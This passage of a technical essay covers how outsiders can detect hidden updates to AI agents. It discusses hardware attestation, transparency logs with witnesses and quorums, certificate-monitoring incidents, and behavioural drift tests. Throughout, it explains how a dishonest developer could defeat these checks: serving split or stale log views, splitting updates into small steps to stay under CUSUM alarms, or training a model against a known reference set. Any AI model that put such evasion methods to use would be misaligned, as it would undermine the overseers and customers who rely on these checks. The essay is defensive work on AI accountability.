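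Measuring each reload is practical if the files are small. A server that hashes 2 GB per second would need about 19 minutes for the 2.3 TB directory of Llama 3.1 405B, but only a tenth of a second for a 200 MB adapter. It could hash the base model once and each adapter as it arrives. An agent that trains continuously is harder to measure, because its weights change in memory without anyone loading a file. The training software would have to treat each update as a reload and extend the register before using the new weights.

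### What attestation cannot rule out

The whole scheme depends on the chipmaker. Customers have to trust that the chipmaker designed the protected area correctly, kept its keys safe and didn't sign a false certificate. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes the track record as weak and says chipmakers publish little about how their designs work, which makes independent checks difficult.

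Physical access is an even bigger problem. According to the same essay, researchers in 2025 broke protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA with less than $1,000 of equipment. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats KNOX defends against. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, also accepts in *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) that the technology does not stop all such attacks and depends partly on the data centre's security.

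These exclusions matter more for catching hidden updates than for the usual use of TEEs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that provides the computers. TEEs are normally meant to protect the two owners from that company. But a developer who wants to hide an update owns the model and may also own the computers. In that case, its staff can open the machines whenever they want. If they extract a signing key, they can produce a valid report for the logged version while running another.

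Apple images the components of each server before sealing it, and a third-party observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Devices also spread their requests across nodes without revealing the user's identity, so someone who compromises one node cannot use it to target a chosen person. This makes secretly tampering with a few machines less useful, but it offers less protection if Apple itself decides to alter many of them.

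Even with perfect hardware, attestation identifies software without establishing that it behaves well. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this by building two versions of a simulated photo-processing service and entering both in the log. One processed photographs as intended. The other also kept data from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of each photograph almost perfectly. Both passed attestation and returned identical files for 27 test photographs. The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple does this, but it shows why outsiders need to examine the code behind a measurement.

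The confused deputy problem remains too, since the attacker changes only what the agent reads and the measurement stays the same.

Most agents also rely on services outside the protected area. PCC nodes can check one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device, so a request can stay protected as it passes between them. An airline's booking system or another company's search tool provides no such attestation, so a customer may know exactly which model version chose a flight but have no evidence about the software that supplied the prices. Similarly, if the agent's own memory store or the gateway that checks its permissions runs on an ordinary server, attesting the model does not verify that component.

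### Testing without attestation

None of the developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offers such verification, so the only way to check most agents is to ask them questions and look for differences in the answers. Dittmar and colleagues did this with PCC between December 2025 and early March 2026. The questions they repeated gave the same results throughout, so they concluded that Apple had kept the same model, even though it had announced a new one in January.

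How much such a result proves depends on the number of questions. In the simplest case, the agent always gives the same answer to the same question, and an update changes the answers to a fraction *p* of questions. The chance that *n* randomly chosen questions all miss the update is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the update affects 1% of answers, a tester who asks 300 questions will detect it about 95% of the time. If it affects 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 questions for the same detection rate. A hidden trigger, like the secret phrase in *ShadowLogic*, could go undetected after any number of questions that don't contain it.

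Most agents vary their answers at random, which makes small changes harder to detect. Suppose a model's score on a test falls from 80% to 77%, about the size of the drop that Anthropic found in Claude Code. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly this many questions before the change and again after it:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

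The first two numbers come from the chosen risks of a false alarm and a missed change. The calculation assumes that each round uses different questions. Repeating the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

Testing on that scale can run into the provider's limits. Dittmar and colleagues found that 400 consecutive requests in a day could lead PCC to block a device's credential for one to two months, and they needed credentials from several devices to finish their tests. Camargo's proof implies that even a clear difference in scores would not reveal its cause.

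A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the tester. PCC hides who sent each request, so Apple would struggle to treat researchers differently. Most other services link every request to an account, and could keep serving the old version to known auditors' accounts.

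## Split views, gossip and witnesses

A provider that recognises an auditor's account can show the auditor a different log as well as a different model. Inclusion and consistency proofs don't prevent this, because each reader checks them against tree heads from the same operator.

### Two versions of entry 7

Suppose the developer runs the seven-entry log described earlier, signs the grants in it, and wants to let one customer's agent make payments without evaluators finding out. Everyone has already seen the first six entries, so the developer writes two versions of the seventh.

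| | What the customer's agent gets | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 6 | The same | The same |
| Entry 7 | Agent gains permission to make payments | Engineers correct a typo in the instructions |
| Leaf hash | j | j′ |
| Root | H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ H(0x01 ‖ i ‖ j)) | H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ H(0x01 ‖ i ‖ j′)) |

Here k covers entries 1 to 4, and i covers entries 5 and 6. The customer's gateway, which accepts only logged grants, receives i and k as an inclusion proof and computes the first root. The evaluator downloads all seven entries, finds no such grant and computes the second root. Both had saved the six-entry root, H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ i), and each receives a valid consistency proof from it to its own new root. Both tree heads carry the developer's valid signature.

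Neither reader can discover the other tree from their own data. If they compare tree heads, though, they find that the operator has signed two different roots for a log of seven entries, which an honest operator never does.

Omissions and stale views also hide entries, but they leave different evidence. In an omission, the operator signs a promise to add the grant to the log but never adds it. Everyone sees the same log, so comparing tree heads doesn't expose the omission. The evidence is the signed promise the operator broke.

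In a stale view, the operator keeps showing the evaluator the six-entry tree head after customers have moved on to the seven-entry one. The two heads don't conflict, since the second extends the first. But a certificate log has to sign a fresh head at least once per merge delay. To keep the evaluator at six entries for longer than that, the operator must sign a six-entry head with a later date than the seven-entry head, which contradicts it.

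An attack may succeed even when the log is complete and everyone sees the same one. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a "hidden version" attack on software updates, in which the attacker logs a malicious version, gives it only to the victim, and immediately releases a clean version to everyone else. The malicious version is in the log, but hardly anyone ever runs it. The equivalent for an agent would be a permission grant that the developer revokes a minute later. The paper suggests a minimum time between releases, so that a quick replacement triggers an alert.

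### Gossip and its costs

Gossip is the exchange of tree heads among a log's readers. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to do this without new infrastructure. A browser attaches the largest tree head it has to its requests to websites, and each website replies with the largest one it has. Websites therefore pass heads from one visitor to another. If two heads have the same size, their roots must match. If the sizes differ, the recipient requests a consistency proof from the log.

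Two signed heads with the same size and different roots prove misconduct, so any recipient can stop trusting the log and pass the heads on. If the sizes differ and the log doesn't answer a request for a consistency proof, the cause may be a network fault rather than misconduct. Chuat and colleagues treat this case as a warning that each recipient has to confirm independently. A monitor with a full copy of the log can determine whether the heads are consistent by computing the root at the smaller size and comparing it with the signed one.

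Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of users gossiping. When browsers and websites exchanged only tree heads, the extra queries to the log amounted to 8.58% of the gossiping users' secure connections. Sending two heads and the proof that links them cut this to 0.0058%, because recipients seldom needed to ask the log for a proof. The design also worked with few participating websites. With 287 websites, 70% of gossiping browsers held a tree head from the past day, and with google.com alone, 64% did.

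Agents would benefit less from this design. Browsers visit many sites with no connection to the log's operator, but a customer's app may contact only the developer's servers, which can drop evidence against the developer. Customers would need somewhere else to exchange heads, such as the servers of companies that supply the agent's tools.

Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*, proposed using network equipment to collect tree heads instead. Routers and switches copy any tree head that passes through them unencrypted. A separate program later requests proof from the log that the collected heads are consistent, using a connection that doesn't reveal which device collected them. The log's operator therefore can't tell which readers it could deceive without being caught.

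To estimate the coverage, Dahlberg and colleagues traced routes from about 3,500 networks for 20 days. If the 32 largest networks collected tree heads, they would cover 31.6% of the measured address space for a log server run by Google and 58.1% for one run by NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Coverage is lower for Google because it has servers close to most users, so fewer devices lie on the route. The method fails if an attacker controls a reader's whole connection. It also requires logs to send tree heads in plain text, while most internet traffic is moving to encryption.

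Privacy is another obstacle. Sharing a tree head reveals little, because everyone normally sees the same one. But a signed timestamp belongs to one certificate, so a browser that reports it also reveals which website the user visited. Asking the log for an inclusion proof reveals the same information to the log's operator. Chuat and colleagues would therefore require the user's consent before a browser reports a timestamp whose certificate is missing from the log. Reporting a missing grant to an agent can be even more sensitive, since it may reveal that the agent can spend the customer's money.

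### Auditing signed timestamps

Exchanging tree heads can't reveal an omission, because all the heads match. To detect omissions, Chrome sends Google a random selection of the certificates that opted-in users encounter, along with the signed timestamps, and Google checks that the logs contain them.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) compares this auditing with gossip and with plain Certificate Transparency. Treitz and Künnemann used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within a given model. Their model assumes perfect cryptography. They tested for accountability, which means that whenever a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence identifies everyone responsible and nobody innocent.

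| Design | Who must be honest for a false certificate to be traced to its authority | Can a monitor identify a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the logs | No |
| Gossip about tree heads | The monitor and the logs | Yes, if the monitor is honest |
| Timestamp auditing | The monitor | Yes, if the monitor is honest |

In plain Certificate Transparency, a corrupt authority can issue a false certificate while a corrupt log hides the entry from the monitor, so the monitor finds nothing wrong. A developer that runs its own log can carry out the same attack alone, which makes the assumption of an honest log weakest for agents.

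Auditing removes that assumption because the browser sends the monitor the certificate, signed by the authority, and the timestamp, signed by the log. If the monitor knows which certificates the domain's owner requested, it can recognise the false one and identify the authority that signed it without the log's help. It can also check whether the certificate was added to the log as promised.

Gossip gives the monitor only a tree head, signed by the log but not by the certificate authority. A dishonest log could give a browser a legitimate certificate and the head of a tree that includes it, then show the monitor a tree without it. When the browser forwards its head, the log can't prove that the two trees are consistent, so the monitor correctly identifies the log as at fault. But because the monitor never sees the certificate, it may raise an alarm about a harmless one, and it can't identify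 the authority that issued a false one.

A dishonest monitor can receive a false certificate and ignore it, and outsiders can't tell whether it ever received the certificate. Treitz and Künnemann show that the monitor can solve this problem by giving the browser a signed receipt. When the domain's owner later finds the false certificate in use, the receipt is evidence against the monitor. They present this as a demonstration, not a finished proposal.

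For agents, the result suggests that customers' software should keep the signed grant and its inclusion proof as well as the tree head. Two conflicting heads prove that the log has split. The grant also shows who signed the permission that evaluators couldn't see.

Auditing a sample of entries works better against widespread attacks than targeted ones. If each customer has a 1% chance of reporting any given entry, a hidden entry used with 100 customers has a 63% chance of being reported, while one used with a single customer has a 1% chance. A customer with a lot at stake should therefore report every entry.

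### How a witness checks a tree head

Gossip and auditing find a problem after somebody has already relied on the log. A witness acts earlier, checking that each new tree head is consistent with the last one it saw before signing it. Readers reject heads that don't have enough of these cosignatures.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* defines one call for this, named add-checkpoint. (Log engineers call a signed tree head a checkpoint.) The witness has a list of logs with their public keys, and for each log it needs to store only the latest head it has cosigned. The exchange works as follows:

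1. The log sends its new tree head, the size of the last head that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness looks up the log and checks its signature. It answers with error 404 if it doesn't know the log, or 403 if no signature matches a key it trusts.
3. It checks that the old size is no larger than the new one (otherwise error 400) and matches its own record. If the record differs, it returns error 409 with the size it has stored, so that the log can try again with the right proof.
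4. If the two sizes are equal, it checks that the roots are identical, and returns error 409 if they aren't. If the log has grown, it verifies the consistency proof, and returns error 422 if the proof fails.
5. It saves the new head.
6. It returns a cosignature that includes the current time.

Suppose an honest witness has cosigned the version of the log that includes the payment grant. The developer then submits the evaluator's version, which also has seven entries. The witness refuses to cosign it because the sizes match but the roots differ. If the developer first adds an eighth entry to the evaluator's version, the developer needs a proof that this version extends the one with the grant, and no such proof exists. If the developer claims that the witness last signed at size six, the claim won't match the witness's record. The witness may also keep the rejected request, which carries the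 developer's signature and could be evidence of misconduct.

A witness must compare the old size with its record and save the new head atomically, meaning that no other request can come in between. Suppose a witness whose last recorded head has size six receives two requests at once, for heads of size seven and nine, and checks both against size six. If it saves and signs the nine-entry head first and the seven-entry head second, its record goes back to seven. The log can then submit a different eighth and ninth entry and get a second signature at size nine, so that an honest witness has endorsed both sides of a split view. Restoring a witness from an old backup could cause the same problem.

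### What a cosignature tells a reader

When a witness first receives a tree from a log, its recorded tree size for that log is zero and the consistency proof is empty. It therefore signs whatever tree it receives, even if the log rewrote its whole history the day before. Niels Möller asks what such a signature means in *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a post to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures. Möller suggests that it describes the state of the witness, not the state of the log. The witness has recorded this tree, so it can detect a later attempt to remove something from it.

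Rasmus Dahlberg, who had earlier worked on the network-equipment design, disagreed that a cosignature makes no claim about the log. Möller (2022) replied that two cosignatures from the same witness do make one, because they show that the larger tree contains everything in the smaller one. A reader who sees only one cosignature must assume it might be the witness's first. Möller later restated the meaning of a timestamped cosignature as three claims by the witness: it has seen this tree from this log, the tree is the latest it has seen, and the tree contains every entry it has ever cosigned for that log.

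A monitor that downloads every entry in a cosigned tree has every entry the witness had cosigned by then. If the customer relies on the same witness, the payment grant must eventually appear in the monitor's copy or the witness will stop signing. If the customer and the monitor have no witness in common, the developer can show each of them a different tree without anyone noticing, even if every witness is honest. Möller adds that witnesses should be able to fetch a tree head anonymously, so that the log can't choose which version to serve based on who is requesting it.

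### How many cosignatures to require

Readers can protect themselves by requiring a quorum, which is a minimum number of cosignatures from an agreed list of witnesses. Suppose there are *N* witnesses on the list and every reader requires *k* of them. A split view needs two conflicting tree heads with *k* cosignatures each, or 2*k* in total. If each witness signed only one of the heads, there could be at most *N* cosignatures. The rest must come from witnesses that signed both:

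double signers ≥ 2*k* − *N*

To show different users conflicting versions of the log, a developer needs a quorum of witnesses to sign each version. Only a dishonest, hacked or faulty witness would sign both. With 10 witnesses and a quorum of 7, the two versions need 14 signatures in total, so at least 14 − 10 = 4 witnesses must sign both.

| Cosignatures required, out of 10 | Double signers needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
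|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

With 10 witnesses, a quorum of five gives no protection against split views, because the developer can show each half a different log. Requiring all 10 gives the most protection, but a single broken server would then stop every update.

Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this rule in *Think Global, Act Local* and examined how it reduces availability. If 3 of the 10 witnesses are dishonest and refuse to answer, a quorum of 7 requires all the honest ones to be online all the time, which they consider unrealistic. They simulated certificate logs, assuming that at most one witness in eight was dishonest and that honest witnesses were online 99% of the time.

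Customers and monitors can use different quorums. If there are *N* witnesses, and customers require *a* cosignatures while monitors require *b*, the developer needs at least *a* + *b* − *N* witnesses to sign both versions of the log to create a split view. With 10 witnesses, customers could accept 5 cosignatures and monitors could require 9, and a split view would still need 4 witnesses to sign both. That might suit an agent that can't wait for slow witnesses, since monitors usually have more time.

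A quorum can also limit stale views if the monitor accepts only recent cosignatures. An honest witness that has signed the seven-entry head won't sign the six-entry one again. Once 7 of 10 witnesses have signed the new head for the customer, only the other 3 can honestly renew the old one. The developer again needs 4 dishonest witnesses to keep the monitor on the old head.

### Getting the entries to monitors

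Witnesses needn't hold any entries, so if the developer gives a monitor no entries after the sixth, a witness could at most tell the monitor that a larger tree exists. The April 2026 text of the witness protocol doesn't provide a way for the monitor to ask. Its section on how monitors obtain tree heads reads "TBD", with a warning that a log must not be able to separate clients from monitors by splitting the tree or serving monitors a stale view. The possible remedies it mentions are for logs to collect extra cosignatures for monitors or for witnesses to deal with monitors directly.

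A companion specification, *Transparency Log Mirrors*, offers a partial answer. A mirror keeps a public copy of the log and cosigns a tree head only after it has stored all the entries and made them available. It uses two calls:

1. Someone sends the new tree head through add-checkpoint. The mirror checks it as a witness would and records it as pending, but does not yet sign it as a mirror.
2. Someone uploads the missing entries through add-entries, in packages of up to 256. Each package comes with a proof that its entries belong to the pending tree.
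3. When the mirror has saved every entry, it signs the head and publishes it with the entries.

If the customer's gateway required a mirror's cosignature before it honoured a grant, the developer would have to send the grant to the mirror first. An evaluator could then read the grant on the mirror even if the developer's server left it out. This works only if the mirror is honest and evaluators know where to find it. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues prove that no split view is possible between a client and an honest mirror if both use the same set of witnesses and few enough of those witnesses are dishonest.

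### Large groups, other logs and blockchains

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes CoSi, a system designed for thousands of witnesses instead of ten. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree that passes their signatures up to the log and merges them into one short signature, with a note of which witnesses were missing. In a test, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. With more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 colluders could not create a split view.

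CoSi also protects a reader whose internet connection the attacker controls. The proof arrives with the data, so the reader doesn't need to contact anyone to check it. Gossip fails in that situation because the attacker can block or replace every message.

Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues use fewer witnesses and a simpler procedure. The log sends its tree head to each witness separately, and the witnesses never communicate with one another. The reader then asks the witnesses for their recent signed heads and accepts one that enough of them have signed. Each reader can set its own rule, such as requiring a particular witness. The C2SP protocol also uses independent witnesses, but the log collects their cosignatures and attaches them to the tree head so that readers can check them offline, as in CoSi.

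Another option, proposed by Hof and Carle, is for a log's operator to submit each tree head to a log that someone else runs. This requires less of the second operator than joining a witness group. Two AI developers could record each other's tree heads this way, though two operators are easier to corrupt than a quorum of ten.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that records an agent's tool calls and, after every 100 events, writes a 32-byte root to a blockchain with a link to the previous root. When they created a second version of the history at ten different points, the prototype detected all of the forks with the blockchain and none without it. The test compared the false history with the published roots of the true one, so it shows that the comparison works once a verifier has the right roots.

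Publishing roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a secondary network that bundles transactions before settling them there. Both figures depend on assumed fees and currency prices. Using fewer, larger batches costs less but gives an intruder more time to alter events before their root is public.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five options and say that only a blockchain doesn't require the parties to agree on an intermediary in advance. Their comparison doesn't include a log with independent witnesses. Readers still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the agent. A developer that gave customers one account and evaluators another could recreate the split view, with both versions permanently on the chain. The blockchain doesn't store the entries, so the developer can publish a root and withhold the grant behind it.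 The developer can also publish late, which nobody will notice unless they are watching.

| Design | What the reader checks | What could still allow a split view |
|---|---|---|
| CoSi | One merged signature from a large group | Enough dishonest witnesses |
| Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues | Signatures that the reader collects from each witness | Enough dishonest witnesses, or readers with different lists |
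| C2SP witnesses | Cosignatures that the log attaches | Enough dishonest witnesses, or readers with different lists |
| Blockchain | A root published from a known account | Different accounts for different readers |

For a developer's log, C2SP witnesses plus at least one mirror look like the most practical choice. The specifications exist, readers can check the result offline, and the mirror gives evaluators the log entries themselves. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies are already in dispute and can't agree on any witnesses.

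### Who could witness an AI developer's log

Logs are increasingly run by the parties they are meant to hold accountable. Under the IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), each certificate authority would log everything it issues, and other parties would check and cosign the log. Mih's draft also assumes that an agent's operator runs the agent's log, and it defines a witness as a party other than the operator. An AI developer could follow either model, but it would need to find other parties to act as cosigners or witnesses.

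Most existing witnesses are at an early stage. In spring 2026, Google listed witnesses for development and staging and was still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness may well encounter bugs. IPng Networks, a small network operator, runs witnesses for testing and staging as a courtesy to other log users. Shared lists at witness-network.org let log operators reach several witnesses with one application.

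Counting servers can exaggerate how independent a witness group is. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built devices that volunteers keep in different places. All 15 come from one team at Google, and the article acknowledges only one "reputational unit" behind the network. If one organisation can control 4 witnesses in a group of 10 with a quorum of 7, it can supply all the double signers needed for a split view. A reader should therefore count organisations instead of keys, and Google's witnesses shouldn't count towards the quorum for a log of Google's own agents.

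Syta and colleagues suggest that certificate authorities could witness one another. AI developers could do the same, and a competitor has good reason to report a rival's split view. But developers may rent servers from the same cloud company, run the same witness software or answer to the same government. A bug like the one in the 1F916 Protocol Project's verifier could make every witness that shares the code accept the same false proof. A better group would also include universities, consumer organisations, public evaluators and large customers, span more than one country, and run at least two separately written witness programs.

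The developer also shouldn't be able to choose the witnesses for each reader. If its app contains the witness list, an update could give one customer a list of friendly witnesses, and every check would still pass. The list and the quorum have to be public, the same for customers and monitors, and slow to change. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues leave how to change the list safely to future research.

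Witnesses need no expertise in AI because they never judge the entries. Spotting a fraudulent grant remains the monitors' job.

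## Who reads the log and what they can detect

Witnesses and mirrors can make a fraudulent grant visible to everyone, but somebody still has to read it and object. That is the monitor's job. For a log of agent changes, a monitor would work like this:

1. Fetch the latest tree head, check its signature and cosignatures, and confirm that it extends the last head the monitor accepted.
2. Download every new entry.
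3. Hash the entries, compute the root and compare it with the one in the tree head.
4. Judge each entry, for example by finding out whether the customer really granted a permission.
5. If an entry looks wrong, alert someone who can act.

transparency.dev describes a program that does most of this for the Go language's log, and anyone can run it. The program copies the whole log into a local database, checks the copy against the tree head, and then polls for new entries. Judging is easy in this case, because the program only has to look for duplicates.

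Most customers would rather search the log for their own agent than read every entry, but they cannot tell from the search results whether anything is missing. Suppose a customer uses the operator's search page to find every permission that example-assistant has gained. The operator returns entry 4, the permission to read email, with a valid inclusion proof, but leaves out entry 7, the permission to make payments. The proof shows that entry 4 is in the log, but nothing in the reply shows that it is the only match. A monitor therefore has to download and inspect every entry, even if it is interested in only one agent.

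A verifiable map would make searches safer. It is a hash tree arranged by name instead of by time, so the operator can prove which entries the map holds under a name, or that it holds none. Someone still has to rebuild the map from the full log to check that the operator included every entry.

### Who can judge an entry

Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software, defines four roles. A claimant makes a claim in a signed statement. A believer relies on the claim to do something they wouldn't do if it were false. A verifier can check the claim, and an arbiter can act if it is false. For a web certificate, the claimant is the certificate authority, the believer is the browser, the verifier is the domain owner and the arbiter is the browser's maker.

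The model requires claims to be falsifiable. Blauzvern's talk on software transparency, *The Architecture of Accountability*, gives "Vim is better than Emacs" as a counterexample, since nobody can verify that one text editor is better than another. A log entry describing a model update as "improved" would also be unfalsifiable. The sample manifest's reason, "retrained to reduce billing errors", is better, but a verifier would also need to know how the developer counted the errors.

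One entry can contain several claims that need different verifiers. In the phone update example from Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, the phone maker's security team checks the update's hash and confirms that the version number is unique, while a security company checks the update for malware. The same approach works for an agent's entries.

| Claim | Claimant | Believer | Verifier | Arbiter |
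|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the agent is running the adapter with this hash | Developer | Customer's app | Anyone who can check the server's attestation | Large customers, regulators |
| Weights: no other manifest has this number | Developer | Customer's app | Any reader of the log | Large customers, regulators |
| Weights: the update reduces billing errors on a named test | Developer | Customers | Evaluators who can run the test | Large customers, regulators |
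| Memory: these bytes are the ones the agent last saved | Agent's software | Agent's software in the next session | Anyone with the memory and the latest seal | User, hosting platform |
| Memory: this account number came from the supplier | Agent's software | Agent, when it pays | User or supplier | User |
| Permission: the customer granted this | Whoever signed the grant | Gateway | Customer | Gateway's operator, bank |

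Any reader can check the manifest numbers, so one volunteer could do it for everyone. An outside monitor that finds a suspicious permission grant can only forward it to the customer.

### What monitors have caught and missed

On 14 September 2015 Symantec, which ran a large certificate authority, issued an advance version of a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google discovered it through the public logs. The certificate came from an internal test and was valid for one day.

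Symantec investigated and admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Its first count had included less than 1% of the total, even though Symantec had full access to its records.

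The 2,458 certificates show a limit of relying on owners to watch for their own names. An unregistered domain has no owner to alert, so only someone who checks the whole log against a general rule will notice a certificate issued for it. In an agent log, a grant signed with the key of an invented customer would pose the same problem.

At the time, Chrome required logging only for certificates with extended identity checks, so the logs could not show every certificate Symantec had issued. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. If Symantec did not log a new certificate, Chrome might show warnings to visitors of sites that used it.

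Evidence can also go unnoticed in a public log for months. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had made an error during internal testing. It had submitted the certificates to public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

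Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitor that alerts its customers to certificates issued for their domains. It lists three failures in its own monitoring: the system did not send alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses, its filters were too weak for staff to keep up with the volume by hand, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

Even after outsiders noticed the certificates, Cloudflare took time to recognise the problem. On 1 September, somebody posted about them on a news forum. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its vulnerability programme. They saw a message on a public mailing list on 3 September, 30 hours after the first of those reports. Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, counted three certificates still valid that day. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, blocked the certificates about ten and a half hours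 after Cloudflare saw the message, and Fina had revoked them all within 20 hours.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and it calls the detection lucky. Unlike browsers, most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 accepts unlogged certificates, so the certificates would still have worked in that software if Fina had not logged them.

Few domain owners read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, calculated that in 2018 even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 28 GB a day. Owners therefore rely on third-party monitors with search pages. Li and colleagues compared five of these monitors on 6,000 websites, which had about three million certificates in total. No monitor returned a complete list of certificates for every site, and for some sites even the five lists combined were probably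 incomplete.

*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing from the results in these earlier experiments. Sun, Lin and colleagues built a "watcher" that sends the same query to several monitors and compares the answers. In a 52-day trial in early 2020 and follow-up experiments, it found 14 likely faults in six monitors. One monitor's search was case-sensitive, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would have missed a fraudulent certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

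The monitors may have fixed these faults since, but an agent log could easily repeat them. The log should reject any agent name that isn't in one standard form, so that nobody can hide a permission grant under a variant such as "Example-Assistant". Customers with much at stake should use at least two monitors, which would also help if one stays silent on purpose.

### What a changed hash leaves out

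A domain owner can read a certificate and recognise it as false, but a monitor can't tell from a manifest how new weights will behave. The manifest for entry 3 shows only that the adapter's hash changed from 7d10... to e3b9..., so the new adapter might be almost identical to the old one, or it might approve payments that the old one refused.

To learn more, someone has to compare how the two versions behave. Nagaraj proposes a fixed reference set of inputs, x₁ to xₘ, and a measure of how far the model's answers to them have moved:

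D(old, new) = Σᵢ Σ_y P_old(y | xᵢ) × log( P_old(y | xᵢ) / P_new(y | xᵢ) )

P_old(y | xᵢ) is the probability that the old version gives answer *y* to input xᵢ, and P_new is the same for the new version. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose one reference input is an email that asks the agent to pay an unconfirmed account. The old version refuses 80% of the time and the new one 60%. With natural logarithms, this input contributes

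0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092

If refusals had fallen only to 79%, the contribution would be about 0.0003. That change is one-twentieth as large, but the divergence is about 300 times smaller, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.

The size of a weight change is a poor substitute for this measure. Nagaraj changed a toy model's 24 weights by the same amount in two different directions, and one change produced about 2.3 times as much divergence as the other.

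For an agent that keeps learning, Nagaraj adds up the divergence between each version and the next. Nagaraj acknowledges that this total measures activity rather than distance from the starting point, so an agent that changes and then changes back has a positive total even though it behaves as it did at first. The total can also understate change, which is more dangerous. Divergence grows roughly with the square of an update's size, so a developer who splits one update into 100 equal steps in the same direction cuts the total to about a hundredth.

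The same trick works against an alarm that Nagaraj recommends, called CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Dₜ − κ)

Dₜ is the divergence at the latest step and κ is an allowance for normal variation. The alarm sounds when Cₜ passes a threshold. In simulations it detected hidden drifts of three increasing sizes after seven, one and zero steps, with no false alarm in 150 honest runs of 5,000 steps each. But if the divergence stays below κ at every step, Cₜ never rises above zero, so a monitor should also compare the current version directly with the last approved one. Any scheme that logs an update only when the divergence passes a threshold needs the same comparison.

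The reference set used to catch a dishonest developer has to stay secret. If the developer knows the inputs, it can train the model to keep its old answers to them and change everything else. Anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the inputs to the developer's servers, so the set becomes less secret with each use. Nagaraj recommends replacing the set periodically.

The formula also needs the probability of each answer, which many services don't disclose. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services return with each token (a word or part of one). It reports that these can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, even though they vary slightly between identical requests.

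*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from the text of the answers alone. It searches for inputs where two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If the service is set to pick the most likely token nearly every time, a tiny change in the model can switch the answer. It costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

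Such tests need far fewer requests than measuring a three-point drop in a score, which takes about 2,900 questions per round. Like a hash, though, they show that something changed but not whether it matters, and either new weights or new serving software can trigger them. They are most useful for finding gaps in the log, because if the answers change and no new entry appears, the monitor has a reason to question the developer.

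### The smallest change a test can detect

Nagaraj proves that every behavioural test has a blind spot. Let δ be the smallest divergence that the test can distinguish from noise. The test misses every change ΔW to the weights W for which

D(W, W + ΔW) ≤ δ

If ΔW is zero, so is the divergence. The model's probabilities vary continuously with its weights, so the divergence does too, and it can't jump from zero to δ. The test therefore misses every change smaller than some positive distance *r*, in any direction. A more precise test lowers δ and may shrink *r*, but *r* stays above zero as long as δ does.

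The proof doesn't give the size of *r* or show that any of the hidden changes would do harm. Some have no effect, such as adding the same constant to the score of every possible answer. The proof also treats weights as continuous, while computers store them in small steps, so in principle a model's smallest possible change could be larger than *r*. A bigger practical concern is that even a drastic change in behaviour that the reference set doesn't cover leaves the measured divergence at zero.

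A developer can also hide a slow drift by making the learning process noisier. If σ is the size of the noise and μ the rate of the hidden drift, the time needed to detect the drift from the path of the weights grows in proportion to

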